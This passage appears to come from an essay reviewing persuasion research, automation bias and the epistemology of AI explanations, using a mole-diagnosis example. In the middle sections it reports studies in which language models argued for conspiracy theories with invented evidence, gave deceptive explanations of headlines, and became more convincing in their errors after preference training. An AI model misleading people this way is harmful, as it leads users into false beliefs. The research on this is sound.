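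About ten days later, a caller who claimed to be conducting a campus survey asked the students for their opinions again. Among students who had read the likeable administrator's interview without expecting to discuss it, the average opinion change had shrunk from 2.6 to 1.7 points on a 15-point scale. Among those who had expected to discuss it, the change held steady, at 2.5 points and then 2.8.

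The experiment supports the theory less firmly than this pattern suggests. Chaiken found no significant difference between the two groups in how much the arguments or the administrator's likeability affected them. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) also points out that a student can notice that a message has six arguments without evaluating any of them, so the number of arguments may itself be a cue.

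The two theories differ on how the processes combine. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence as people scrutinise the arguments more. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, explain that in the heuristic-systematic model a heuristic can also add to the arguments' effect or bias how people read them. This bias matters for AI explanations. A woman who trusts the system may study its description of her mole and find it convincing partly because of that trust. Her acceptance would then depend on both the source and the reasons.

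### The 1981 experiment

Petty and colleagues avoided the counting problem by giving every message eight arguments. They played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recording that proposed a compulsory exam in each student's main subject before graduation. Half heard that the exam might start the following year, and so affect them, and half that it might start in ten years. Half believed the recording was based on a report by a high school class, and half on one by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The strong arguments used data, such as evidence that exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about the author's friend, who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

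The table gives average attitudes towards the exam on a standardised scale, where higher is more favourable.

| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Averaged over the two sources, strong arguments improved attitudes by 1.11 points when the exam was imminent and by 0.34 when it was ten years away. The expert source improved attitudes by 0.12 points when the exam was imminent and by 0.71 when it was ten years away. Only the effects of 1.11 and 0.71 were statistically significant.

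Petty and colleagues inferred the routes from this pattern and didn't ask students what they had been thinking. They measured attitudes only once, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted. They did ask students which arguments they remembered. Students recalled about as many whether the exam was distant or imminent, and those who recalled more didn't agree more. An AI user who can repeat an explanation hasn't necessarily been persuaded by it.

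The effects of source and argument are also hard to separate. Students rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 out of 11 when the Commission backed him and 5.7 when the school class did. The quality of his arguments made a larger difference, with ratings of 7.6 for strong arguments and 4.9 for weak ones. Good reasons can therefore raise acceptance by making the source look competent.

According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supports the model's central prediction. It is less certain whether personal relevance also makes people think more objectively. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls the results on that question "somewhat unstable".

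### Rebuilding the experiment with AI explanations

Researchers could show laypeople photos of harmless moles that an AI system wrongly calls melanoma, along with photos it classifies correctly. Some explanations would give good reasons, naming warning signs visible in the photo, such as a lopsided shape. Others would give irrelevant reasons, such as the mole being brown. Both kinds would match in length, tone and number of reasons. Some participants would read that hospital specialists had tested the system, and others that a school computing class had built it. To vary what is at stake, the researchers could tell participants either that their own clinic will adopt the system next month or that a clinic abroad may do so in ten years.

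The experiment should also give some participants a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma. Most laypeople can't judge arguments about moles the way students can judge arguments about exams, so raising the stakes alone may only make them look harder for cues. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate how often people would accept the wrong verdict if the elaboration likelihood model is right.

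| Participants | Good reasons, hospital system | Good reasons, school project | Poor reasons, hospital system | Poor reasons, school project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little at stake, had the lesson | 65% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| Much at stake, had the lesson | 65% | 60% | 35% | 30% |
| Much at stake, no lesson | 65% | 45% | 60% | 40% |

Among people who had the lesson but have little at stake, the system's reputation changes acceptance by 20 points, and the quality of the reasons changes it by 5. When they have much at stake, reputation changes acceptance by 5 points, and the quality of the reasons changes it by 30. People without the lesson produce the same figures as those with little at stake, but because they lack knowledge rather than motivation. An experiment that varied only the reasons and the source could detect reliance on a cue, but couldn't tell which of the two people lacked.

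More thinking doesn't always protect people in this example. When the school project gives good reasons, acceptance of its wrong verdict rises from 45% to 60% as the stakes go up, because the mole really is lopsided and a short lesson doesn't teach people how many harmless moles are lopsided too.

The researchers would also have to decide what makes a reason good. Petty and colleagues tested arguments on students and counted as strong those that drew mainly favourable thoughts, so "strong" meant convincing to people who think about the argument. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examines whether those arguments are also better by the standards of sound reasoning. For the moles, dermatologists could rate how sound each reason is, and a separate group of laypeople could rate how convincing it is.

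Chaiken's methods would give some direct evidence of the route. She timed students' reading and then gave them three minutes to list their thoughts, which raters classified as about the message or the speaker. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, the number of favourable thoughts about the message correlated with opinion change at 0.41, compared with 0.20 among the others. However, students listed their thoughts after giving their opinions, so some thoughts may have been justifications.

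### One feature can work in three ways

In the elaboration likelihood model, the same feature can act as a cue, act as an argument or change how much people think. For example, an AI's verdict on a photo of a mole might come with the words "94% confident". The number is a cue for a hurried reader who accepts the verdict because 94% is high. It is an argument for a careful reader who knows that such verdicts are right 94% of the time and uses it as evidence about the mole. A third reader may think more because of the number, looking at the photo again because 94% seems surprisingly high for such an ordinary mole.

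To find out which is happening, researchers can also vary the quality of the reasons. Suppose that without the confidence figure, 60% of people accept a verdict with good reasons and 50% accept one with poor reasons. If the figure works as a cue, both rates should rise, for example to 70% and 60%. If it makes people think harder, the gap between the rates should widen, for example to 70% and 40%. The average would stay at 55%, so a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that the figure had no effect.

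Kruglanski and Thompson describe an experiment by Puckett and colleagues (1983) in which a socially attractive source increased agreement with strong arguments and reduced agreement with weak ones. This suggests that people read the attractive source's message more carefully.

So nobody can label a feature in advance as producing deference or persuasion, because that depends on how a particular reader uses it. This flexibility also makes the model hard to refute, a criticism that Simply Psychology notes, since a researcher can choose whichever role fits the results. A fair test has to specify the expected role beforehand.

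### Are cues and arguments different in kind?

Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division into two routes. In their "unimodel", cues and arguments are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from them in the same way. In the mole example, a person might reason that lopsided moles are usually cancer, this mole is lopsided, and so it is probably cancer. They might also reason that the system is usually right, it classified this mole as cancer, and so it probably is. Both inferences combine a general belief with a particular fact. *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change* (Kruglanski, 2020) sets out cues and arguments side by side in this form.

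The 1981 results seem to contradict this view, but Kruglanski and Thompson explain them differently. The information about the source was short and came before the long arguments, so people with little motivation may simply have used whatever was easiest to take in. They found the same problem in all 13 prominent studies they examined, where the cue seemed easier to process than the arguments and never came after them.

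They therefore repeated the exam scenario with a one-page résumé of the man proposing the exam. When the exam would affect students' own university, their average attitude on a scale from −4 to 4 was 0.22 if the résumé showed an expert on higher education and −0.95 if it showed a specialist in physical education. When it would affect only distant universities, his expertise made no significant difference. The source therefore mattered more to people with more at stake, the reverse of the 1981 pattern. In another experiment, having to remember a nine-digit number removed the advantage an expert gained from a long résumé, but not from a two-sentence summary.

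They also produced the 1981 pattern without any cue. In their fourth experiment, 174 students read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones. Replacing weak short arguments with strong ones raised attitudes from 0.93 to 2.20 when the exam was ten years away, but only from 1.12 to 1.32 when it was imminent. Strengthening the long arguments raised attitudes from 1.51 to 1.59 when the exam was ten years away and from 0.33 to 1.94 when it was imminent. The short arguments, like the source's credentials in 1981, had more effect when the exam was distant.

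A defender of two routes could reply that the long résumé worked by biasing how students read the arguments, which were of mixed quality. Kruglanski and Thompson checked the thoughts that students listed and found little sign of this. The résumé influenced students through their thoughts about the exam in general and through new arguments they came up with themselves. The article drew 15 commentaries, including ones by Petty's and Chaiken's groups, and Kruglanski and Thompson replied in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). A later comparison, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, supports the elaboration likelihood model and argues that treating the two routes as different in kind helps explain when and how attitudes change.

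The dispute affects how to design the AI experiment. An AI system's name is a few words long and usually appears before its explanation, so simply replicating the 1981 experiment would repeat its flaw. Researchers could add a version in which participants read a full page about the system's test results and then a one-line reason for its answer. A stronger effect of the test results on people with more at stake would support the unimodel.

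Even if the unimodel is right, we can still ask whether someone deferred to the system or was persuaded by its argument, because the two rest on different premises. Evidence that the system often errs undermines the belief that it is usually right, while photos of harmless lopsided moles undermine the belief that lopsided moles are cancer. But how much someone thought no longer shows which premise they used. A person who spends an hour studying the system's test results and then accepts its verdict has still deferred, and a person who glances at "the halves do not match" and agrees has accepted an argument with hardly any thought.

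### Could automation bias be a kind of persuasion?

Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. Chaiken likewise counts people as persuaded when they agree because they like the speaker. Under both theories, believing a diagnosis of melanoma just because an AI system gave it counts as persuasion by a cue. Automation bias could be the special case in which the cue is that a machine gave the answer.

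Persuasion theories best fit errors of commission, in which someone believes a wrong directive and acts on it. They fit errors of omission poorly. When the aid in Skitka's flight simulator failed to announce an event, it displayed nothing, and it is a stretch to treat that as a message that all was well. A student may also follow a directive without believing it is right, which changes her behaviour but not her attitude.

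By definition, automation bias can also occur on the central route. A pilot who thinks carefully about an aid's reasons takes that route, but he still shows automation bias if he skips the check on the aid. Petty and Cacioppo define attitudes as evaluations of things as good or bad, so applying their theory to a factual belief, such as a diagnosis, extends it.

Automation bias and persuasion therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. A psychologist who reports that an AI system "persuaded" people may be counting people who ignored its reasons. The narrower definition adopted earlier separates the two by counting as persuasion only the effect that the explanation adds to the bare answer.

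### How researchers have applied the theories to AI

Researchers were already using these theories before chatbots wrote explanations. In 2018, Springer and Whittaker studied the E-meter, a program that used a written passage to estimate how positive its author felt. One version showed only a gauge, while the other also coloured each word by the emotion the program associated with it. This transparency made some people think the program was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. It helped people who had no idea how the program worked, but people who already had a theory about how it worked focused on its flaws.

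Springer and Whittaker suggested that people judge a system by the peripheral route as long as it meets their expectations, and switch to the central route when it doesn't. They based this on an analogy with earlier findings and did not measure the routes. Their participants knew how they felt, so they could notice when the system misread their feelings. A layperson looking at a mole may have no expectation that the AI could violate.

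Some later work links each type of message to one processing route. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, plans a dataset that separates rational persuasion from manipulation, and assumes that manipulation relies on heuristic processing and rational persuasion on systematic. Neither theory supports this pairing. Trusting a qualified doctor is a heuristic, and often a sensible one. And people can examine a misleading argument at length and still accept it. The route also depends on the reader, so researchers can't identify it from the wording alone.

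In a more relevant study, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their judgements after seeing an AI's answer, which was deliberately wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. Over the 12 cars, people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and corrected a mistake by following the AI 0.6 times.

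In Matschak and colleagues' statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more (a coefficient of 0.80) and held it more responsible for the result (0.66). Both were associated with more wrong switches (0.27 and 0.33). With both held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong switches (−0.26). The researchers conclude that explanations can help people spot errors, but also make them trust the AI's competence and feel less responsible, which leads to overreliance.

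Most of this chain rests on correlations. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, which made the AI seem somewhat more transparent (0.19). The explanations were barely related to wrong switches (a correlation of 0.105). That amounts to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over the 12 cars, which could easily be chance. Participants also rated their trust after finishing the task, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it as competent to justify their choice.

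Matschak and colleagues describe trust and shifted responsibility as "heuristic pathways", but acknowledge that they didn't measure how people processed the explanations. They suggest tracking eye or mouse movements in future studies. Even this tracking might not settle whether trust in the AI's competence is a shortcut. Someone who trusts the AI because its explanation looks technical would give the same questionnaire rating as someone who has checked the listed features against what she knows about cars and found them sensible.

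## Testing whether good reasons win over bad ones

If people accept an answer because of the reasons in its explanation, sound reasons should persuade them more than unsound ones. True claims should also have an advantage, because sound reasons are usually easier to find for a true claim than for a false one. Researchers have tested both predictions. When an AI system is free to argue for either side, true claims have little or no consistent advantage. But people do respond to some flaws in the reasons.

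### Why the truth might be easier to argue for

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, see theoretical grounds for expecting true claims to persuade better than false ones, but note that a persuader who doesn't care about the truth can pick whichever argument works best. They suggest having models argue for a claim with some people and against it with others, a test that works even when nobody can verify the claim. If the arguments for and against are equally persuasive, the models' persuasive power doesn't depend on which side is true.

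Raw acceptance rates are a poor measure of whether arguments for right answers are more persuasive than arguments for wrong ones, because people often know the right answer already. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-choice quiz questions while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose people working alone would have got 71% right. Claude would then have raised the share of right answers from 71% to 88.6% and the share of wrong ones from 29% to 45.7%, about 17 points each, so its arguments would have been about equally persuasive either way.

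Jones and colleagues, who did record people's first answers, found a truth advantage only among those who were already confident.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reduced the problem of prior knowledge by using claims that people were unsure about. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they found partly believable and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75 took part. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. Each person then chatted with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, the model was also allowed to invent evidence.

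| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between promoting and debunking the theories could easily be due to chance. Among the newer models, Claude was better at promoting them and Gemini at debunking them. No group went without a conversation, but Costello and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who chatted about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

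The truth did better in two respects. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth, people also wrote mock social media posts before and after the chat. Debunking made them much less willing to share posts supporting the theory, while promoting it had little effect on sharing. People persuaded of the theory may have held their new belief less firmly or worried about their reputation.

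Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its false persuasion by about two thirds and left its debunking roughly as effective as before. This was partly because the model stopped arguing for the theory in 15% of the conversations, often because setting out accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Debunking therefore gained its advantage because the model had fewer arguments to choose from, not because people became better at spotting false ones. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

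People didn't seem to notice that they were hearing worse arguments. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 and of those against at 3.84. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations where the model followed its instructions, people rated the AI somewhat better overall when it debunked the theories, so they don't generally prefer bad arguments.

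The false beliefs were also easy to reverse, at least immediately afterwards. People who had heard arguments for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then chatted with a new copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Because people received both a warning about the source and a rebuttal of its claims, it's unclear whether their belief had depended on trust in the AI or on its arguments. Deference may have played some part, since people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions.

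### Honest and misleading explanations of headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI answers with and without explanations, which the conspiracy experiments did not do. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict of "true" or "false", which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. About half of them also saw an explanation, which GPT-3 had generated by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because" after being given the headline.

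The table shows average belief after the feedback, calculated from the study's regression.

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, people still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but when it added an explanation, they believed the false ones more. The explanation moved belief a further quarter of a point in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline. Danry and colleagues say that explanations lowered belief in true headlines by an extra 0.72 points, but in their model 0.72 is the difference between the effect on true headlines and the effect on false ones.

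They also conclude that misleading explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more after reading the misleading ones. This comparison is flawed because ratings have more room to change when the AI disagrees with them. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point if the AI agrees, but down three if it disagrees. Misleading explanations may have produced bigger changes simply because they contradicted what people already thought.

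Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, but the explanations made no significant difference. After a wrong verdict with no explanation, people still believed false statements (3.48) much more than true ones (2.43). Many probably knew too little about the trivia to resist even an unexplained answer, so their acceptance of it looks like deference.

The most direct test of reasons sorted the explanations by logic. An explanation was valid if its being true would guarantee a right verdict. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, belief in the headline rose by 0.92 points with a valid explanation and 0.57 with an invalid one, compared with a right verdict. A wrong verdict with no explanation had raised belief by 0.71. Invalid explanations therefore seem to have added nothing to the verdict's effect, while valid ones increased it. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding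 that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, the validity of its explanation made no significant difference. People may need less reason to doubt a claim than to believe it. The evidence is limited in both cases, because there were only 28 misleading explanations of headlines. The researchers also sorted explanations that GPT-3 had already written, so the valid and invalid ones may have differed in other ways.

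Another result suggests that deference to AI doesn't fully account for the added effect of explanations. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but adding an explanation didn't increase that likelihood more for them than for anyone else. People who considered themselves well informed about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a misleading explanation.

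### How good reasoning can lead to a false belief

A person can respond to reasons and still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. Danry and colleagues give the example of a headline that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis. An AI system could support it by mentioning lyophilization and chromatography, two processes that manufacturers use to make vaccines. There is no evidence that either causes significant emissions, but a reader who doesn't know that may find the argument reasonable.

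The same thing can happen to the woman with the mole, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that before reading the explanation she thinks there is a 30% chance that the mole is a melanoma. She reads that its halves don't match, looks at the photo and agrees. She believes that 80% of melanomas are lopsided but only 10% of harmless moles are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives her new odds:

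(30 × 80) : (70 × 10) = 2,400 : 700, or a 77% chance of melanoma

Now suppose she knew that 40% of harmless moles are lopsided:

(30 × 80) : (70 × 40) = 2,400 : 2,800, or a 46% chance

She reasons equally well both times, and goes wrong in the first case only because she has one wrong belief about harmless moles. She would also have ignored a bad reason if she could recognise it. If the explanation had said only that the mole is brown, and she had known that most moles of either kind are brown, her estimate would have stayed at about 30%.

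A reader who pays attention to reasons can still accept well-argued false claims as readily as true ones. A researcher who only compared her responses to true and false claims might wrongly conclude that she ignores reasons. Equal acceptance of true and false claims is therefore weak evidence of deference. To find out whether reasons matter, researchers have to vary them in a way that readers can recognise, as the comparison of valid and invalid explanations did.

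Costello and colleagues make a related distinction between "local" truth, whether each statement in an argument is true, and "global" truth, whether its conclusion is. In their first three experiments, most statements the models made in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations where its statements were most accurate, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points. The model could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, so checking each statement separately wouldn't have exposed the error.

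Being convinced by reasons makes someone's belief more likely to be true only if she can judge whether those reasons are good. Someone who carefully follows an argument to a false conclusion may need a fact the argument left out, rather than to think harder.

### When readers can check the reasons

Explanations should help most when everything needed to check them is in front of the reader. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

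A highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. A wrong answer therefore can't have a sound explanation. Even so, in the first study, with 340 people, the highlights reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no reliable difference in small and medium ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. An explanation therefore helps when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. Two other results support the idea. When the explanation was a written list of steps ("left, up, right") that people had to trace through the maze themselves, they overrelied about as much as with no explanation. They overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents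 instead of one.

In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But they had practised with feedback, so they may simply have learned that blue meant "wrong".

Later experiments with language models have had mixed results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success. It tested people on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When people saw an explanation from ChatGPT-5, they followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also corrected 47.5% of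 its errors, compared with 27.5%. With explanations, their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's.

Explanations did not help with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing piece of a pattern. People who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any format, though the differences between formats weren't statistically significant. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations of such puzzles raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

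The maze results suggest why the two tasks differed. Readers can check a written argument against an LSAT question line by line because both are text. They have to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into the picture to check it, much as they would with a list of steps through a maze. This explanation is a guess, because Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group and used different AI models for the two tasks.

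People also don't always benefit from an argument they can check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether AI answers to competition-style maths problems were right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference may be due to chance, but the reasoning clearly didn't help much. The students could already judge most of the answers without it, just as people could solve the small mazes without help.

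Zhu and colleagues then used language models in place of human judges to compare many more answers. Wrong answers from more accurate models tended to be harder to catch. For one model, training on preferences between answers also made errors harder to catch. After that training, judges who read the reasoning caught 60.2% of the wrong answers they had missed without it, down from 71.7%. This fits the argument that training for approval makes errors more convincing, although it shows an effect on language models, not people. Rewording the reasoning without adding information didn't help the judges.

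Showing people sources may be safer than showing them explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents. They worked faster, with no loss of overall accuracy, when they saw either relevant passages from the document or a language model's explanation. But the explanation made them rely more on the AI and miss errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. Readers can compare an answer with a passage, whereas the explanation came with a recommended decision.

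### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can also be wrong about how the AI reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems or how closely it matches human reasoning) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer). A model can faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer, or give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Plausibility also depends on the reader, since a doctor may spot a flaw in technical language that impresses a patient.

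To test faithfulness, researchers often change the features that an explanation mentions and see whether the answer changes. If an explanation cites the mole's lopsided shape, they could edit the photo to make the mole symmetrical. If the system still answers "melanoma", the shape probably wasn't the deciding factor. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests are unreliable for language models, which may change their answer because of a missing comma. They also doubt that these models can report how they reached an answer, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as the answer, with no separate record to draw on.

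There is even less reason to expect a faithful explanation in the mole example, because the language model that wrote it didn't choose the label. GPT-3 was likewise given the verdicts on the headlines before it explained them. These explanations are closer to arguments for a given answer than to records of how anyone reached it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That seems too strict for arguments that people can check. A path that reaches the exit of a maze without crossing a wall shows that the exit is right, however the AI found the path. Faithfulness matters more when readers can't check the argument and use it to judge the system instead. If the woman accepts the diagnosis because the system seems to have examined the mole's shape and border as a dermatologist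 would, an unfaithful explanation misleads her about how the system reached it.

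## Telling trust in the system's word from being convinced by its reasons

Suppose the woman with the mole tells a friend that she has a melanoma, and the friend asks how she knows. She could say "The system told me", or she could hold up the photo and say "The two halves don't match." In the first case she relies on testimony, which means she believes something because someone said it. The second answer gives her friend a reason to examine. Philosophers have studied this difference in detail, and their work shows why it is hard to apply here. Unmatched halves point to cancer only if lopsided moles are usually cancerous, and the woman probably learned that from the system too.

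### Believing a speaker and believing an argument

Hinchman argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) that a speaker can give a listener a reason to believe something either by influencing his evidence or by inviting him to trust her. If she tells him that it is noon and he gives her word no weight, she has grounds to feel slighted, because he has turned down her invitation. She has no such grounds if he only doubts her watch or overheard her telling someone else.

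Speakers can also withdraw the invitation and still stand by the claim. In another of Hinchman's examples, someone mentions that a famous paradox is older than her friend thinks, adds "don't take my word for it", and names a book where he can look it up. She still claims the paradox is older, but her friend should now believe it because of the book. An AI answer with a link to a source can work this way if the reader opens the link, but a reader who doesn't is still taking the system's word.

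Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, likewise separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. In his view, a speaker who tells people something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives them a reason to believe it that differs from ordinary evidence. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out one of his arguments. A detective will stop trusting a footprint if he learns that someone planted it to make him believe something. Speech is also a deliberate attempt to influence what people believe, yet we don't discount it for that reason. Moran concludes that a speaker's word isn't mere evidence. The reviewer replies that people can also plant evidence to help someone, so a speaker's word may still be a special kind of evidence.

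The review also gives the example of a man with a strong Scottish accent who tells you that he is Scottish. If only the accent convinces you, you believe what he told you but you don't believe *him*. Similarly, a reader who accepts "melanoma" because the sentence reads smoothly has relied on neither the system's word nor its reasons.

Following an argument is different again, because the listener needn't trust the speaker's sincerity. A juror can follow a lawyer's excellent case for a conclusion the lawyer doesn't believe. The reviewer takes Moran to treat the premises of an argument as an exception to his account of telling. That makes sense, because someone who argues for a conclusion normally offers her premises for the listener to judge.

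### Does trust need evidence of reliability?

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before taking her word. Reductionists think she does, because they hold that testimony justifies a belief only through other sources of knowledge, such as the listener's memory of how often the speaker has been right. Anti-reductionists think that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives examples that favour each side. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. But someone who believes an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counts against the claim seems gullible.

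Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a modest form of reductionism. Listeners need evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this particular statement, but they don't have to prove that testimony in general is reliable, which Fricker thinks is hopeless. By that standard, the woman's good experience with a chatbot's tax advice doesn't entitle her to believe its assessment of a mole.

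Fricker also separates the evidence a listener already has for a claim from the evidence the speaker's word adds. Confusing the two can make trust look like the cause of a belief when it is the result. Suppose the woman looks at the photo, decides for herself that the mole looks cancerous, and concludes from the system's agreement that it is reliable. She would report high trust in the system on a questionnaire, although her belief didn't depend on that trust. Some of the experiments on AI advice measured trust only after the task, so they can't rule this out.

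People may also be bad at judging who deserves their trust. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) accepts a version of Fricker's argument that listeners need evidence of reliability, but argues from psychological research that monitoring speakers works no better than blind trust. Readers have even less to monitor when a language model makes fluent errors.

Lackey takes a middle position in *Learning From Words*. She argues that listeners need some positive reasons for trust, but that the speaker also has to actually be reliable. One of her examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a creationist teacher who accurately teaches her pupils about human evolution without believing it. The pupils can still gain knowledge because they learn from the teacher's words, not from her beliefs. If Lackey is right, people could learn from what a language model writes even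 if it had no beliefs.

### Can a language model give its word?

Hinchman and Moran hold that a speaker must intend to give her listener a reason and must answer for what she tells him. A language model may be unable to do either. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1973 that assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs. Schlangen (2025), a computational linguist, argues that only persons can assert anything and that chatbots, which aren't persons, produce only "loose talk".

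Many other authors hold that chatbots do make assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* points out that objections like Williams's may be less decisive than they seem. People might be able to gain knowledge from a sentence as long as information inside the system reliably caused it, whether or not that information counts as a belief.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong considerations on both sides. They look at how assertion develops in children and propose an intermediate category of "proto-assertion" for chatbots. On a rival view, a chatbot speaks for somebody else, as a press officer speaks for a company. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss how AI systems can generate such proxy assertions on behalf of people. If the chatbot were a proxy, the woman would have somebody to hold responsible for a wrong diagnosis. But Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots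 and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxies can't fill the responsibility gap, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares using a chatbot to make-believe. On this account, the output is literally meaningless because it is produced without any intention to communicate, but users treat it as meaningful and can learn from it. Mallory calls this "quasi-testimony" and connects it to how scientists learn from instruments. *Chatting with Bots* rejects both the proxy view and the make-believe view. Marsili suggests that chatbots satisfy some conceptions of assertion better than others, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

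If a language model can't testify, accepting its bare answer is like reading a thermometer. A parent who reads 39°C has reason to believe it only if she has grounds to think the thermometer is accurate. The anti-reductionist case for trusting strangers is hard to apply to such a system. One argument for it, which goes back to the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that people have a natural disposition to tell the truth. A thermometer has no such disposition, and it is doubtful that a language model does.

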